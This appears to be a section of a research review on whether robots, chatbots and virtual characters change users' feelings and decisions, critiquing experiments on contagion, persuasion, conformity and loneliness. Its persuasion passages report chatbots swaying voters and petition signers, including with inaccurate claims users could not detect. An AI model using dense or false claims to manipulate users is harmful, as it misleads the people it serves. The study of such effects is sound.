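People's beliefs about computers may have changed since 2013. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), participants played the prisoner's dilemma with partners described as a person, a rule-based program or a language model. Early in the game, they cooperated less with the supposed rule-based program than with the supposed language model, which they thought was more capable of emotion. If users think a chatbot's emotions mean something, its expressions may affect them more than those of the programs de Melo and colleagues described.

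Users can also learn a machine's intentions when it shows no emotion. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a chatbot or a person. Once they could exchange messages, they cooperated with the chatbot at least as much as with a person. A single exchange was enough, and it didn't need emotional language. This fits the idea that players mainly want to know what their partner will do, but the researchers didn't vary the chatbot's emotional tone, so they couldn't test whether emotion would have added anything.

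### What skin and heart measurements can reveal

Choi, de Melo and colleagues (2014), in *Physiological evidence for a dual process model of the social effects*, tried to identify which participants relied on feelings and which on inference. They first recorded participants' skin conductance while showing them 36 pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures, and used the recordings to divide the participants into highly sensitive and less sensitive groups. They expected the highly sensitive group to rely more on feelings and the less sensitive group to rely more on inference. During the games, they treated skin conductance as a sign of arousal. They treated a slowing heart rate as a sign of unpleasant feeling, because heart rate tends to slow more after unpleasant pictures than after pleasant ones.

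In the first experiment, 79 people played a stag hunt for 25 rounds with each of three characters, all using tit-for-tat. One smiled after joint cooperation and looked angry after exploiting the player, another did the reverse, and a third stayed neutral. Sensitive players had stronger skin conductance responses. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the first character's friendliness at 0.95 and the second's at −0.75, while less sensitive players rated the two much alike. But the two groups cooperated at similar rates, with sensitive players cooperating in 41% of rounds with the first character and 33% with the second, compared with 40% and 35% for less sensitive players. Either process could produce that pattern, and the overall difference between the characters wasn't quite significant (p = 0.08).

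For the main experiment, Choi and colleagues recruited 50 people to play a prisoner's dilemma and designed three characters for which the two processes predicted different results. All three characters again played tit-for-tat.

| Character | Expressions | Cooperation by highly sensitive players | Cooperation by less sensitive players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Anger when the player exploits it, sadness after both defect | 23.5% | 40.6% |
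| Soft | Joy after both cooperate, regret after exploiting the player | 38.2% | 30.9% |
| Cooperative | All four | 32.0% | 52.0% |

According to the researchers, people who catch moods should cooperate most with the soft character and least with the strong one. People who reason strategically should exploit the soft character's regret, give way to the strong character, and cooperate most with the cooperative character, whose intentions are clearest. The sensitive players chose like people who catch moods, and the less sensitive players chose like people who reason strategically. When sensitive players exploited a character, an angry response raised their skin conductance and slowed their hearts more than a neutral one did.

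This is the most direct attempt to separate the two processes with machines, but there are reasons to doubt the published numbers. The cooperation rates come from 15 sensitive and 21 less sensitive players, yet the statistical tests imply a sample of 50. The standard deviations are around 0.05, but people's cooperation rarely varies so little, and in the first experiment they were about 0.3. The figures would make more sense as standard errors. The true standard deviations would then be roughly 0.15 to 0.27, and the differences between characters, measured in standard deviations, would be far smaller than they appear.

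Physiological measures are also a poor way to separate feeling from inference. A person's heart can slow because they are paying attention to something new, and Choi and colleagues cite research linking this kind of skin sensitivity to better sustained attention. The sensitive players may have studied the faces more closely and concluded that the strong character was hostile. If they felt something, it may have been guilt at exploiting the character or fear of retaliation, rather than the anger it displayed. Less sensitive players may also have had feelings that the skin measurements didn't detect.

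A stronger test would check whether a player's reaction in one round predicted their choice in the next. It would also compare players who had to decide quickly with players whom the experimenter had encouraged to reason. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on an existing trait and didn't activate either process experimentally.

Inference can also be used to predict opposite effects from the same expressions. The soft character had the same expressions as the more successful Ethan. In the earlier experiment, de Melo and colleagues argued that players read those expressions as a sign of cooperation and therefore cooperated more. Choi and colleagues expected inference to make players exploit the soft character. Both results are possible, since Ethan's rival smiled when exploiting people and the soft character's rivals didn't. But if regret can invite either trust or exploitation,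 researchers need to say in advance which they expect. The prediction for contagion is no clearer, because a player who caught the character's regret would feel worse.

### When an inference causes the feeling

Inference can also change how a user feels. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion* (Angelika-Nikita, de Melo and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 319 people who reported their feelings after each round of a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. The players thought their partner was a person, but it was a program that played either a generous or an extortionate strategy and showed either cooperative or competitive expressions. Players reported more joy at joint cooperation if their partner had smiled at it, and more joy at exploiting their partner if the partner had smiled at exploiting them.

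They gave these reports before seeing the partner's expression for that round, so they were responding to a pattern they had already seen. A smile alone didn't spread joy. In the round after a smile, 51% of players reported joy if the partner had both a generous strategy and cooperative expressions, but almost nobody did in the other three groups. The payoffs may partly explain the joy in that one group, since generous partners gave players more to be pleased about.

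Players' feelings were only weakly related to what they did next. The outcome of a round predicted their next choice better than whether they had enjoyed it. The exception was joy at joint cooperation, which was associated with further cooperation. Players knew that their partner would see the feelings they reported, so some may have chosen answers to make an impression.

The order of events matters for the two-link model. A player may decide from a partner's expression that the partner is hostile, feel angry as a result, and defect because of the anger. The expression would have changed the player's feeling, and the feeling would have changed the decision, but this would not be contagion because the anger came from a belief about the partner. To show contagion, an experimenter therefore has to measure both what the player felt and what the player believed about the partner, and establish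 whether the belief came first.

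## The case that words and social pressure, not mood, change decisions

A third, more sceptical view is that machines change people's decisions through what they say and through pressure to go along, and that users' feelings contribute little. On this view, the woman bought the mining shares because of the advice, however cheerful she felt.

This view makes a different prediction from the other two when the words stay the same and only the emotional expression changes. In that case, a sceptic expects little effect on decisions through either feeling (a × b) or inference (c′).

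### A robot that urges people on

Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2021), in *The Robot Made Me Do It*, had 180 psychology students play a game called the balloon analogue risk task. The player presses a key to pump up a balloon on a screen. Each pump earns a penny, and the player can bank the money at any time and move on to the next of 30 balloons. If the balloon bursts first, the player loses the money from that balloon. Researchers treat the number of pumps as a measure of risk-taking.

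A third of the students played a balloon-pumping game alone. Another third played beside Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall, which gave the instructions and then stayed silent. For the rest, Pepper also spoke whenever a player stopped before 50 pumps or burst a balloon, with remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" The urged students' median number of pumps was 1.23 times that of students who played alone, and their median number of bursts was 1.38 times as high. Students beside the silent robot played much like those who played alone.

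Liking the robot doesn't explain the difference, because students rated the silent Pepper and the talking one almost equally (3.34 and 3.40 out of 5). Students who played alone became more cautious after a burst, while urged students did not. Both results fit social pressure, but Hanoch and colleagues didn't measure mood, and the urging could have made students excited, or embarrassed about stopping. Pepper's question also implied that stopping early was a mistake.

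The hint was correct. The first pump has a 1 in 128 chance of bursting the balloon, the second 1 in 127, and so on, which makes every burst point from 1 to 128 equally likely. A player who plans to stop after n pumps keeps the money only if the burst point is higher than n, so the expected earnings in pence are

n × (128 − n) / 128

That comes to 27.5p for 40 pumps and 30.9p for 52, peaks at 32p for 64, and then falls. Considering one pump at a time gives the same answer. After 40 pumps, the next one has a 1 in 88 chance of losing 40p and otherwise adds a penny, for an average gain of about half a penny. After 64 pumps, the average gain is slightly below zero.

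Pepper therefore urged players to continue when they had stopped too early to earn the most on average, and the urged students earned about 1.20 times as much as those who played alone. Taking more risk was a better decision for anyone who wanted to maximise their winnings, but a player who dislikes risk could still sensibly stop at 40 pumps. The same urging at 80 pumps would have cost people money.

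The effect of urging on pumps is probably real, but the statistics make it look more certain than it is. Hanoch and colleagues used a Poisson model, in which the variance of a count equals its average. For an average of 1,900 pumps, that implies a standard deviation of about 44. Ren and Belpaeme (2024), in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour*, used the same game and reported averages of about 1,860 to 2,005 pumps with standard deviations of about 170 to 250, roughly four to six times what the model implies. Even if Hanoch's students varied that much, the effect of urging would still be about four standard errors from zero. The analysis of earnings, which doesn't rest on the Poisson assumption, gave p = 0.02 compared with playing alone and p = 0.03 compared with the silent robot.

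The effect of urging also didn't recur in the later experiment. Ren and Belpaeme had 38 people play four times, once without a robot and three times with Nao, a robot about half Pepper's height that urged them on with phrases from the earlier study. Players averaged 55 pumps on unburst balloons without the robot, 56 when it only talked, 62 when it also invited them to shake its hand or give it a high five, and 61 when they held it on their laps. Urging alone may have failed because these players already took considerable risk without it.

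Feelings don't easily explain the effect of touch. A wrist sensor recorded less stress when players touched Nao briefly, but not when they held it. After their first game, players who had touched it briefly also said they felt better with the robot than players who had held it. Yet players took about the same amount of risk with either kind of touch. In a second experiment, tapping a plastic box with a similar surface had no effect, which suggests that the influence was social. But the experiments were small, and a wrist sensor can't show whether a player caught the robot's apparent good humour.

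### Moral judgements under pressure from people and machines

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, measured mood. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, most of which asked whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five. A control group answered alone. The other three groups first heard answers that, on 12 of the dilemmas, went against what people usually say. One group heard them from six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call. The other two heard answers the researchers had recorded in advance and presented as coming from an AI system with a robotic voice. One of these groups heard only the answers, while the other also heard a sentence or two of moral reasoning with each.

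Everyone felt slightly worse after the 18 dilemmas about people dying. The change in mood didn't differ clearly between the groups, for either positive feelings (p = 0.51) or negative ones (p = 0.43), but their moral judgements did differ. On a five-point scale, the average distance from a set of reference answers was 1.12 in the group with human companions, 1.23 in the group that heard the AI's reasons, and 1.56 in the group that heard only its answers. Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that gives reasons sways people about as much as a human majority does.

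That conclusion depends on what the reference answers were. If they were the actors' and the AI's answers, a short distance means that people went along with them. But the researchers write in their description of the method that the reference answers came from the control group, and in that case a short distance would mean that people had resisted. The researchers don't report how far the control group's answers were from the reference. The experiment therefore shows that judgements differed between groups without a matching difference in mood, but it is less clear who influenced those judgements and by how much.

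People gave each answer aloud and also wrote it down privately. In the group with human companions, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for an AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for an AI that didn't. People evidently told the group things they didn't believe in order to please it, and saw little need to do so for a machine. If the AI did influence them, it was probably more through its arguments than through pressure.

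The mood result is only weak evidence against contagion. With about 41 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.6 standard deviations, although measuring mood beforehand makes smaller differences somewhat easier to detect. The AI's robotic voice also conveyed little emotion for people to catch. In interviews afterwards, some people in the group with human companions described anxiety, fear of judgement and frustration, and one thought frustration had perhaps led them to agree with the majority. The questionnaire didn't show that this group felt worse than the others, so it may have missed feelings that affected some answers.

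### Facts against feelings in AI persuasion

Much larger experiments on political persuasion support the sceptic's claim about words. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, in which chatbots argued for a political position under randomly assigned instructions. A chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Two strategies that draw on psychology, appealing to the user's moral values and drawing out the user's own views before arguing, did worse than the basic instruction. None of the instructions simply told the chatbot to stir up or display emotion.

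An election study ran the test the other way round, by removing the facts. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for a candidate in Canada's federal election. When the chatbot argued for Pierre Poilievre, the share of people who said they would vote for him rose by 7.20 percentage points, but by only 2.46 points when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. Removing facts made no clear difference to vote choice when the chatbot argued for his opponent, Mark Carney, or in a similar experiment on the Polish presidential election. In a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that the chatbots used emotional appeals less than facts, and that these appeals were less persuasive. However, the researchers left the timing of these appeals to the chatbots, which may have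 used them in response to people who were already resisting.

Chatbots can also produce facts much faster than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, even after the debaters had practised against it. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its advantage over these debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The limits also reduced its factual claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. The limits reduced information more than rapport, but they reduced both, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either.

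The number of claims, rather than their truth, seems to have persuaded people. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could hardly tell which chatbots were giving false information. The sceptical view is therefore no more reassuring than the others, since a calm chatbot can lead users to a bad decision by giving them many dubious statistics, even if it doesn't affect their mood.

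The persistence of these effects is also evidence against mood as the explanation. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 but hadn't disappeared. Any mood that people caught in the conversation would have faded long before then, although it could have made them more receptive to the arguments at the time.

Words also persuade more when the attempt to persuade is open. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one open conversation with a chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, but eight weeks of covert persuasion hardly moved them.

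### When facts don't lead to action

The case for facts is weaker when researchers measure what people do rather than what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people in the UK to sign real petitions, on subjects such as child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Their two experiments involved 14,779 people, and the second compared eight strategies with a neutral conversation.

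| Strategy | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Combine any of the other strategies | 23.7 |
| Plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Build up from small commitments to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The results for the other four strategies fell between those in the last two rows. One of these strategies used vivid imagery to arouse empathy and moral outrage. Giving facts about the issue worked best for changing opinions but worst for getting signatures. Across the strategies, how much people said they had learned predicted changes in opinion but not in signing.

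These results support only part of the sceptic's case. Facts don't explain why people signed, but a ladder of commitments, which is a form of social pressure, did better than arousing emotion. The differences between strategies were small, though, and every strategy increased signing by at least 16 points. The emotional strategy also worked at least about as well as the factual one, and people generally reported the reactions that each strategy aimed to produce.

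### Emotional words and emotional tone

None of these persuasion experiments varied only the machine's emotional expression. An instruction to give facts changes what the chatbot says, how many claims it makes and often how long its messages are. An instruction to arouse outrage also changes the subject matter, because the chatbot has to describe something outrageous. If someone then feels angry about caged pigs, that anger is an integral emotion, one about the subject of the petition, and a leaflet could have caused it too.

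The same distinction matters for audits of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts, among other measures, replies that contain cues such as appeals to guilt or fear. An audit of the words would catch a chatbot that makes a user feel guilty in a calm tone, but it would miss an assistant that reads out interest rates in a thrilled voice, because the words themselves don't appeal to any emotion.

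Almost all of the sceptic's evidence is therefore compatible with contagion. Facts and social pressure may have large effects on decisions while a caught mood adds a small one. Most of these experiments would have missed that small effect because they didn't measure mood before the decision. They also used text, which leaves out the voices and faces that people might copy.

The sceptic can reply that there is no reason to believe in an effect nobody has measured, and that friendly words from machines sometimes do nothing. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots on Reddit*, gave Reddit users awards with a short message from either an apparent person or an obvious bot. Some messages praised the user's logic, empathy or integrity, and others said that the user had won a lottery. None of the awards made users write more,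 or more positively, than users who received no award, and lottery awards from the bot made them write less. But one line from a bot that introduces itself with "beep boop" carries little emotion, and the measure of tone covered only about 50 to 68 users per group.

More direct evidence on the dispute comes from a study of about 7,000 people that tested whether incidental emotion affects decisions. It also comes from experiments that change a machine's tone while keeping its words the same.

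## Do robots, voices and chatbots change how users feel?

Researchers can test the first link, from a machine's expression to the user's feeling, without asking anyone to make a decision.

### Chatting or writing in a journal

Heffner and colleagues compared the 334 people who talked with their chatbot to 193 who wrote journal entries on the same topics. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, with hidden instructions to be empathic and behave like a trusted therapist. Each person in the chatbot group had three conversations of about five minutes on randomly chosen topics, while the journal writers spent about a minute on each topic. Both groups rated their happiness from 0 to 100 after every conversation or entry.

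People were happier after the chatbot than after the journal on nine of the twelve topics, and the difference was larger for unpleasant topics. The researchers ranked the topics by how happy the journal writers felt after them, from gratitude (rank 1) to hurt feelings (rank 12). After adjustment for age, gender, education and depression, their estimates put the chatbot's advantage, in happiness points, at

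−2.09 + 1.69 × rank

For hurt feelings, an average journal writer would be at about 42 and an average chatbot user at about 60, a difference of about 18 points. For gratitude, the difference is close to zero (−0.4).

The two groups seem to have started out alike. People's first messages to the chatbot, written before it replied, were about as long as the journal entries and similar in tone. But Heffner and colleagues appear to have recruited the groups separately instead of assigning people at random. The chatbot users were nearly eight years older on average, and 43% were women, compared with 62% of the journal writers. The researchers also excluded 48 of the 382 people who started in the chatbot group, because they hadn't finished all three conversations or had given the same happiness rating every time. If some people quit because they disliked the chatbot, the remaining ratings are too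 favourable.

Even with random assignment, the comparison couldn't show that the chatbot's emotional tone spread to people. Unlike a journal, a chatbot gives people attention, asks questions and sometimes offers good advice. The conversations were also about five times as long as the journal entries, which gave people more time to recover from a painful memory or move on to a happier subject. A chatbot with no emotional tone might have produced much of the same benefit. To isolate contagion, an experimenter would need two chatbots that give the same attention and advice in different emotional tones.

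In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) varied how a chatbot behaved. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, a chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, and one that was helpful but not empathetic reduced it slightly. A chatbot that was helpful, empathetic, friendly and upbeat reduced it the most, by about as much as a conversation with a person. So a chatbot's manner seems to matter as well as its help. But the researchers added empathy and cheerfulness at the same time, and feeling understood could make someone less lonely without making them more cheerful.

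### A model of happiness after a conversation

To explain why people felt better, Heffner and colleagues adapted a model from research on rewards, in which happiness depends on whether an outcome is better or worse than expected. They replaced the reward with the tone of the user's own messages, on the 0–10 sentiment scale. With their published weights, the model is

happiness = baseline + 2.20 × first gap + 0.55 × middle gap + 0.97 × last gap

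The first gap is the score of the user's first message minus 5, the neutral point. The gap for each later message is its score minus the first message's score, which stands for what the user expected. The middle gap is the average gap for all messages between the first and the last.

The researchers don't state the units of the weights, but happiness points (out of 100) per sentiment point (out of 10) would fit their other results. In an average conversation of nearly four exchanges, users' tone rose by about 2.6 sentiment points on negative topics and fell by about 1.0 on positive ones. If the middle gap is about half the last one, the weights imply that the chatbot's advantage is roughly 4.6 happiness points larger on negative topics, compared with 4.36 in the researchers' simulation.

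Suppose a man tells the chatbot about a friend who hurt his feelings. He writes four messages, which score 2, 3, 5 and 6.

| Part of the conversation | Gap | Weight | Change in happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message | 2 − 5 = −3 | 2.20 | −6.6 |
| Middle messages | average of 3 − 2 and 5 − 2 = 2 | 0.55 | +1.1 |
| Last message | 6 − 2 = 4 | 0.97 | +3.9 |

The model predicts that he will end up 1.6 points below the baseline. If he had written only the first message, as a journal entry, the prediction would be 6.6 points below it. His more positive tone later in the conversation therefore raises the prediction by 5 points, or by 3.9 without the middle weight, which is not statistically significant.

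In the researchers' simulation, the model reproduced about two thirds of the chatbot's extra advantage on negative topics (4.36 of 6.84 points). It was much less accurate for individual conversations, with a typical error of about 23 points.

Heffner and colleagues take the model's success as evidence that emotional expectations are central to how people feel after a conversation. But they never asked people what they expected, and a little algebra removes expectations from the model altogether. If f, m and l are the scores of the first, middle and last messages, then

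2.20(f − 5) + 0.55(m − f) + 0.97(l − f) = 0.68f + 0.55m + 0.97l − 11

The right-hand side is just a weighted sum of how positive the person's messages were, with the most weight on the last message. It again gives −1.6 for the man in the example. The model's predictions therefore fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that people who write more positively, especially at the end, are happier.

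The model doesn't include the chatbot's messages either, so the model's success can't show that people caught the chatbot's tone. In a separate analysis that held the user's tone constant, each extra point of positivity in the chatbot's messages was associated with 0.94 more happiness points. But the chatbot's tone wasn't randomly assigned, and it partly depended on what the user had said.

### When the chatbot copies the user

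Heffner and colleagues also measured how closely their chatbot mirrored its users, as Chu and colleagues had done for companion chatbots. Across conversations, the chatbot's average tone was roughly

3.90 + 0.59 × the user's average tone

That gives a chatbot at about 5.1 for a gloomy user at 2, and one at about 8.6 for a cheerful user at 8.

The researchers also tested whether users followed the chatbot's tone. They measured how well each message predicted the tone of the other side's next message, controlling for the tone of that side's previous one. The influence appeared equally strong in both directions, with a coefficient of 0.35 each way. On negative topics, the chatbot's previous message accounted for 69% of the variation the model explained in the tone of the user's next message, compared with 46% on positive topics.

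This is better evidence than a simple match, but the tone of a person's messages can also change because of the story they are telling. Someone describing a quarrel might mention that the friend later apologised, the chatbot might say it is glad, and the person might then describe making up. The chatbot's cheerful reply would predict the cheerful message after it, although the person would have told the happy ending anyway. Adjusting for the tone of the person's previous message doesn't fully solve this, because a single score doesn't show how the story will continue.

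The results on positive topics are especially hard to explain by contagion. While people talked about gratitude or a perfect day, the chatbot's tone stayed about the same and theirs became slightly less positive. If they had been catching the mood of such a positive chatbot, their tone should have stayed high. The opening question may have prompted an unusually positive first message, as it may have prompted an unusually negative one on the negative topics.

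### Smiles, frowns and facial muscles

Experimenters have much more control over an animated face than over a conversation. In *Communicative Social Intentions Modulate Emotional Mimicry Responses*, Kroczek, Frank and colleagues (2025) showed 68 people video clips of virtual characters while electrodes recorded activity in the participants' cheek and brow muscles. On each of 120 trials, the participant pressed a button to send the character a happy, neutral or angry emoji. The character then smiled or looked angry, whatever the participant had sent.

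Participants' cheek muscles were more active when the character smiled, and their brow muscles were more active when it looked angry. Both differences appeared with all three emojis. After some trials, the researchers also asked people how pleasant they had felt with the character. People reported feeling better after a smile than after an angry look, by about 1.5 standard deviations of the individual differences, but equally aroused after both. The characters therefore affected how pleasant people felt, at least for the second or two that each expression lasted.

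Part of the muscle response may not have been copying. People frowned more at an angry character if they had just sent it a happy emoji rather than an angry one (d = 0.34). Simple copying wouldn't produce that difference, but annoyance at a rude reply would. People also smiled back more strongly after sending a happy emoji than after sending an angry one (d = 0.35). Kroczek and colleagues suggest that people partly judged whether the reply fitted the message, so some inference may come before the feeling even in a reaction this fast.

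Pressing the button to send a happy emoji also activated people's cheek muscles before the character had reacted. The researchers allowed for this by measuring changes relative to the half-second before the character's expression began.

The experiment had no trials with a neutral face, so the whole difference in pleasantness could come from the character's angry looks making people feel worse. It therefore doesn't show that a cheerful assistant would make users feel better. The researchers also didn't test whether the people who copied the expressions most felt the emotions most. Hess and Blairy tested this with human faces and found no relation.

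The results for robots are mixed. Xu and colleagues found that people's moods followed a robot's body language. However, *Exploring LLM-powered multi-session human-robot interactions with university students* (Mauliana, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) found no significant change in mood after any of four weekly conversations with a humanoid robot. The robot, EMAH, used a small language model and matched its face and gestures to the emotion of its replies. Students rated their pleasure, arousal and sense of control on a picture scale before and after each session.

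Only 13 students took part, so the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Even a simple before-and-after comparison with 13 people would need a change of about 0.85 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Average pleasure did rise by 0.3 points on the five-point scale in the first and third sessions.

EMAH was also a poor test of contagion. Its replies could take 6 to 15 seconds when it had to look up facts, and students complained about random expressions that didn't match the conversation. It also chose what to say partly based on the student's emotion, so it didn't display a constant mood that students could catch. Students might have responded differently to a robot that was reliably cheerful and quick to answer.

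### Are people more contagious than machines?

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 146 studies that compared people's reactions to a machine with their reactions to a person who performed equally well. There was almost no average difference in social alignment, which is how far people adapt their internal states and behaviour to a partner (g = −0.004, where g is a version of d adjusted for small samples). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 0.09, so any average difference is probably small.

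The category combines studies of whether people take a partner's advice, move in time with the partner, keep a certain distance, or blur the line between self and other. People can do any of these without catching a mood, so this result isn't strong evidence that machines are as contagious as people. Taking advice is also one of the decisions that contagion is supposed to explain.

The results for feelings are less certain. People's feelings were slightly less pleasant with machines than with people (g = −0.226), but the interval ran from −0.57 to 0.12, and results varied a good deal across the ten studies. The difference in arousal was −0.087 across six studies. The true differences could be zero or large enough to matter in practice.

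Zhou and colleagues compared machines with people, which also can't show that users catch emotions from either. If they caught none from either, the difference would be zero. A test of contagion has to compare emotions, for instance a cheerful machine with a neutral one.

### Feelings after weeks of use

The longer experiments provide little evidence that small changes in mood add up for the many people who talk with chatbots every day, and some of their results suggest the opposite.

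*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* describes a preregistered study of 296 first-term university students. For two weeks, the students either messaged a supportive chatbot, messaged another student they didn't know, or kept a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot reduced negative mood, but only the students who had texted another student were less lonely at the end. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, yet students were more likely to return a person's empathy. This suggests that people don't simply take on the emotional tone of the messages they receive.

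Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the long trial that comes closest to testing tone. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice, or with a more expressive ("engaging") voice. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness and contact with other people. About 327 people used each mode, so a simple comparison of two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. A large lasting effect of the expressive voice is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

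But loneliness changes more slowly than mood. An expressive voice could cheer people up for ten minutes a day without changing how lonely they felt after a month. Everyone in the trial also used the chatbot, so these comparisons can't show whether using it was better or worse than not using it.

In the same trial, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. This is much weaker evidence of harm, because lonely people may be more inclined to talk to a chatbot. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a year-long study of adults in four English-speaking countries. The study suggests that loneliness leads to chatbot use, which may then add to loneliness.

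In a French trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked half their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Compared with the control group, the people asked to have these conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, reported more depressive feelings and ate dinner alone more often.

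Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants, and that people in the AI group enjoyed their conversations and rated them as more pleasant on average than the control group did. People can evidently enjoy talking to a chatbot and still feel worse over the month. Time with friends and family also fell, perhaps because the conversations replaced it. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that the conversations might sometimes prolong rumination or reinforce grievances.

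The trial is large enough to detect differences of about 0.05 standard deviations, so an effect could be statistically significant but too small for most people to notice. It is good evidence about the effect of advising people to have personal conversations with AI every day. It can't show what the chatbots' tone contributed, because participants used different tools and Fréget and colleagues didn't assign anyone a more or less cheerful one. A cheerful chatbot could have improved people's mood during each conversation while the habit of using it made them lonelier the rest of the time.

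### How far to trust the ratings

Almost all of these findings depend on people saying how they feel, so demand effects could inflate them. Suppose a cheerful chatbot really raises happiness by 5 points. If a quarter of its users also add 12 points to their ratings because they think the researchers hope the chatbot works, the average rating rises by 8 points. The extra 3 points come from politeness, so they would make the chatbot's effect on happiness look larger without affecting later decisions through mood.

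Heffner and colleagues considered whether people might have behaved differently just because they knew they were talking to an AI, and cited the similar first messages as evidence against it. But those messages only show how people wrote before the chatbot replied. When people rated their happiness afterwards, some might have felt it ungracious to give a low score after five minutes with a kind and attentive chatbot.

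The virtual characters' effect on pleasantness is open to the same doubt. Each participant saw the characters change from neutral to happy or angry 120 times. On 24 of those occasions, the researchers asked how the participant had felt, so most people could have guessed what the study was about. The muscle responses are harder to fake because they began within a second of the character's expression, but a polite smile also activates the cheek muscle.

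Demand effects are a less likely explanation for the French results. People who wanted to please the researchers by making AI look good wouldn't have reported becoming lonelier. But some may have expected AI to be bad for them, and being told every day to discuss personal matters with a machine could itself make people think about how lonely they are. The number of dinners eaten alone is harder to bias than a mood rating, though it is also self-reported.

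Demand effects could also partly explain why Kaiser and Schallner found a better mood among shoppers who heard a happy voice, and why Tsai and colleagues found one among people who saw a smiling virtual character. Still, these experiments used different machines and measures, and the faces also produced matching muscle activity in viewers. An expressive face or voice can probably make people feel somewhat better or worse for a few seconds or minutes. The evidence is better for valence than for arousal. Arousal rose with Kaiser and Schallner's excited voice but was the same after a character's smile as after its angry look.

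There is good evidence that people can feel better after a conversation with a text chatbot, but not that they catch the feeling from its tone. Studies of robots have produced too few consistent results to support a firm conclusion. No experiment here has shown that a more cheerful machine makes its users more cheerful over weeks. The one that randomly assigned a more expressive voice found no clear effect on how people were doing at the end.

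## Does a caught mood last when the user has a task or a choice?

In many experiments on contagion, people have little to do except look at a face or listen to a voice. While the assistant talked, the woman considering the mining shares would also have to think about the price, her savings and what would happen if the company failed. If that thinking weakens a mood caught from a machine, experiments in which people have nothing to decide will overstate how much the mood can affect a decision.

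### A smile alone, and a smile with a choice

*A Study of Emotional Contagion with Virtual Characters* (Tsai, Bowring and colleagues, 2012) reports three online experiments with still images of four characters from video games and research projects. Each participant saw one character, either smiling or with a neutral face, and rated their own happiness from 0 to 8.

In the first experiment, 415 people saw only the image. In the second, 572 people also read that the character was a coworker they had never met, and that they each had office rooms to decorate. They could work separately, or do all the rooms together in less time. This is a mild version of the stag hunt, with no money at stake. Participants rated how likely they were to help the character, again from 0 to 8, and then reported their mood. In the third experiment, 293 people read the same story, except that at the end they learned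 they would be working with the character, so they had nothing to decide.

The table gives average happiness with the neutral face, followed by average happiness with the smile.

| Character | Image alone | Story and a choice | Story, choice already made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 3.96 → 5.60 | 4.92 → 5.02 | 4.04 → 5.09 |
| Roy | 4.00 → 5.75 | 4.53 → 4.86 | 4.83 → 5.66 |
| Dia | 4.04 → 5.96 | 4.37 → 5.68 | 5.88 → 6.28 |
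| Ellie | 4.49 → 5.27 | 5.24 → 5.69 | 4.76 → 5.95 |
| Average gain | 1.52 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Standard error of the gain | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Tsai and colleagues concluded that having to make a strategic decision weakens contagion beyond the effect of reading about the situation. The first part of this pattern is well supported. The average gain fell by 0.98 points (standard error 0.32) between the first and second experiments, and chance would rarely produce a fall that large. Some of the effect remained, since the 95% confidence interval for the gain in the second experiment runs from 0.09 to 1.00.

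The recovery in the third experiment is much less certain. The gain was 0.32 points larger than in the second, but the standard error of that difference is 0.37, so the data are compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of a full point. A story and a choice together weakened the effect of the smile, but these experiments can't show that the choice contributed anything beyond the story.

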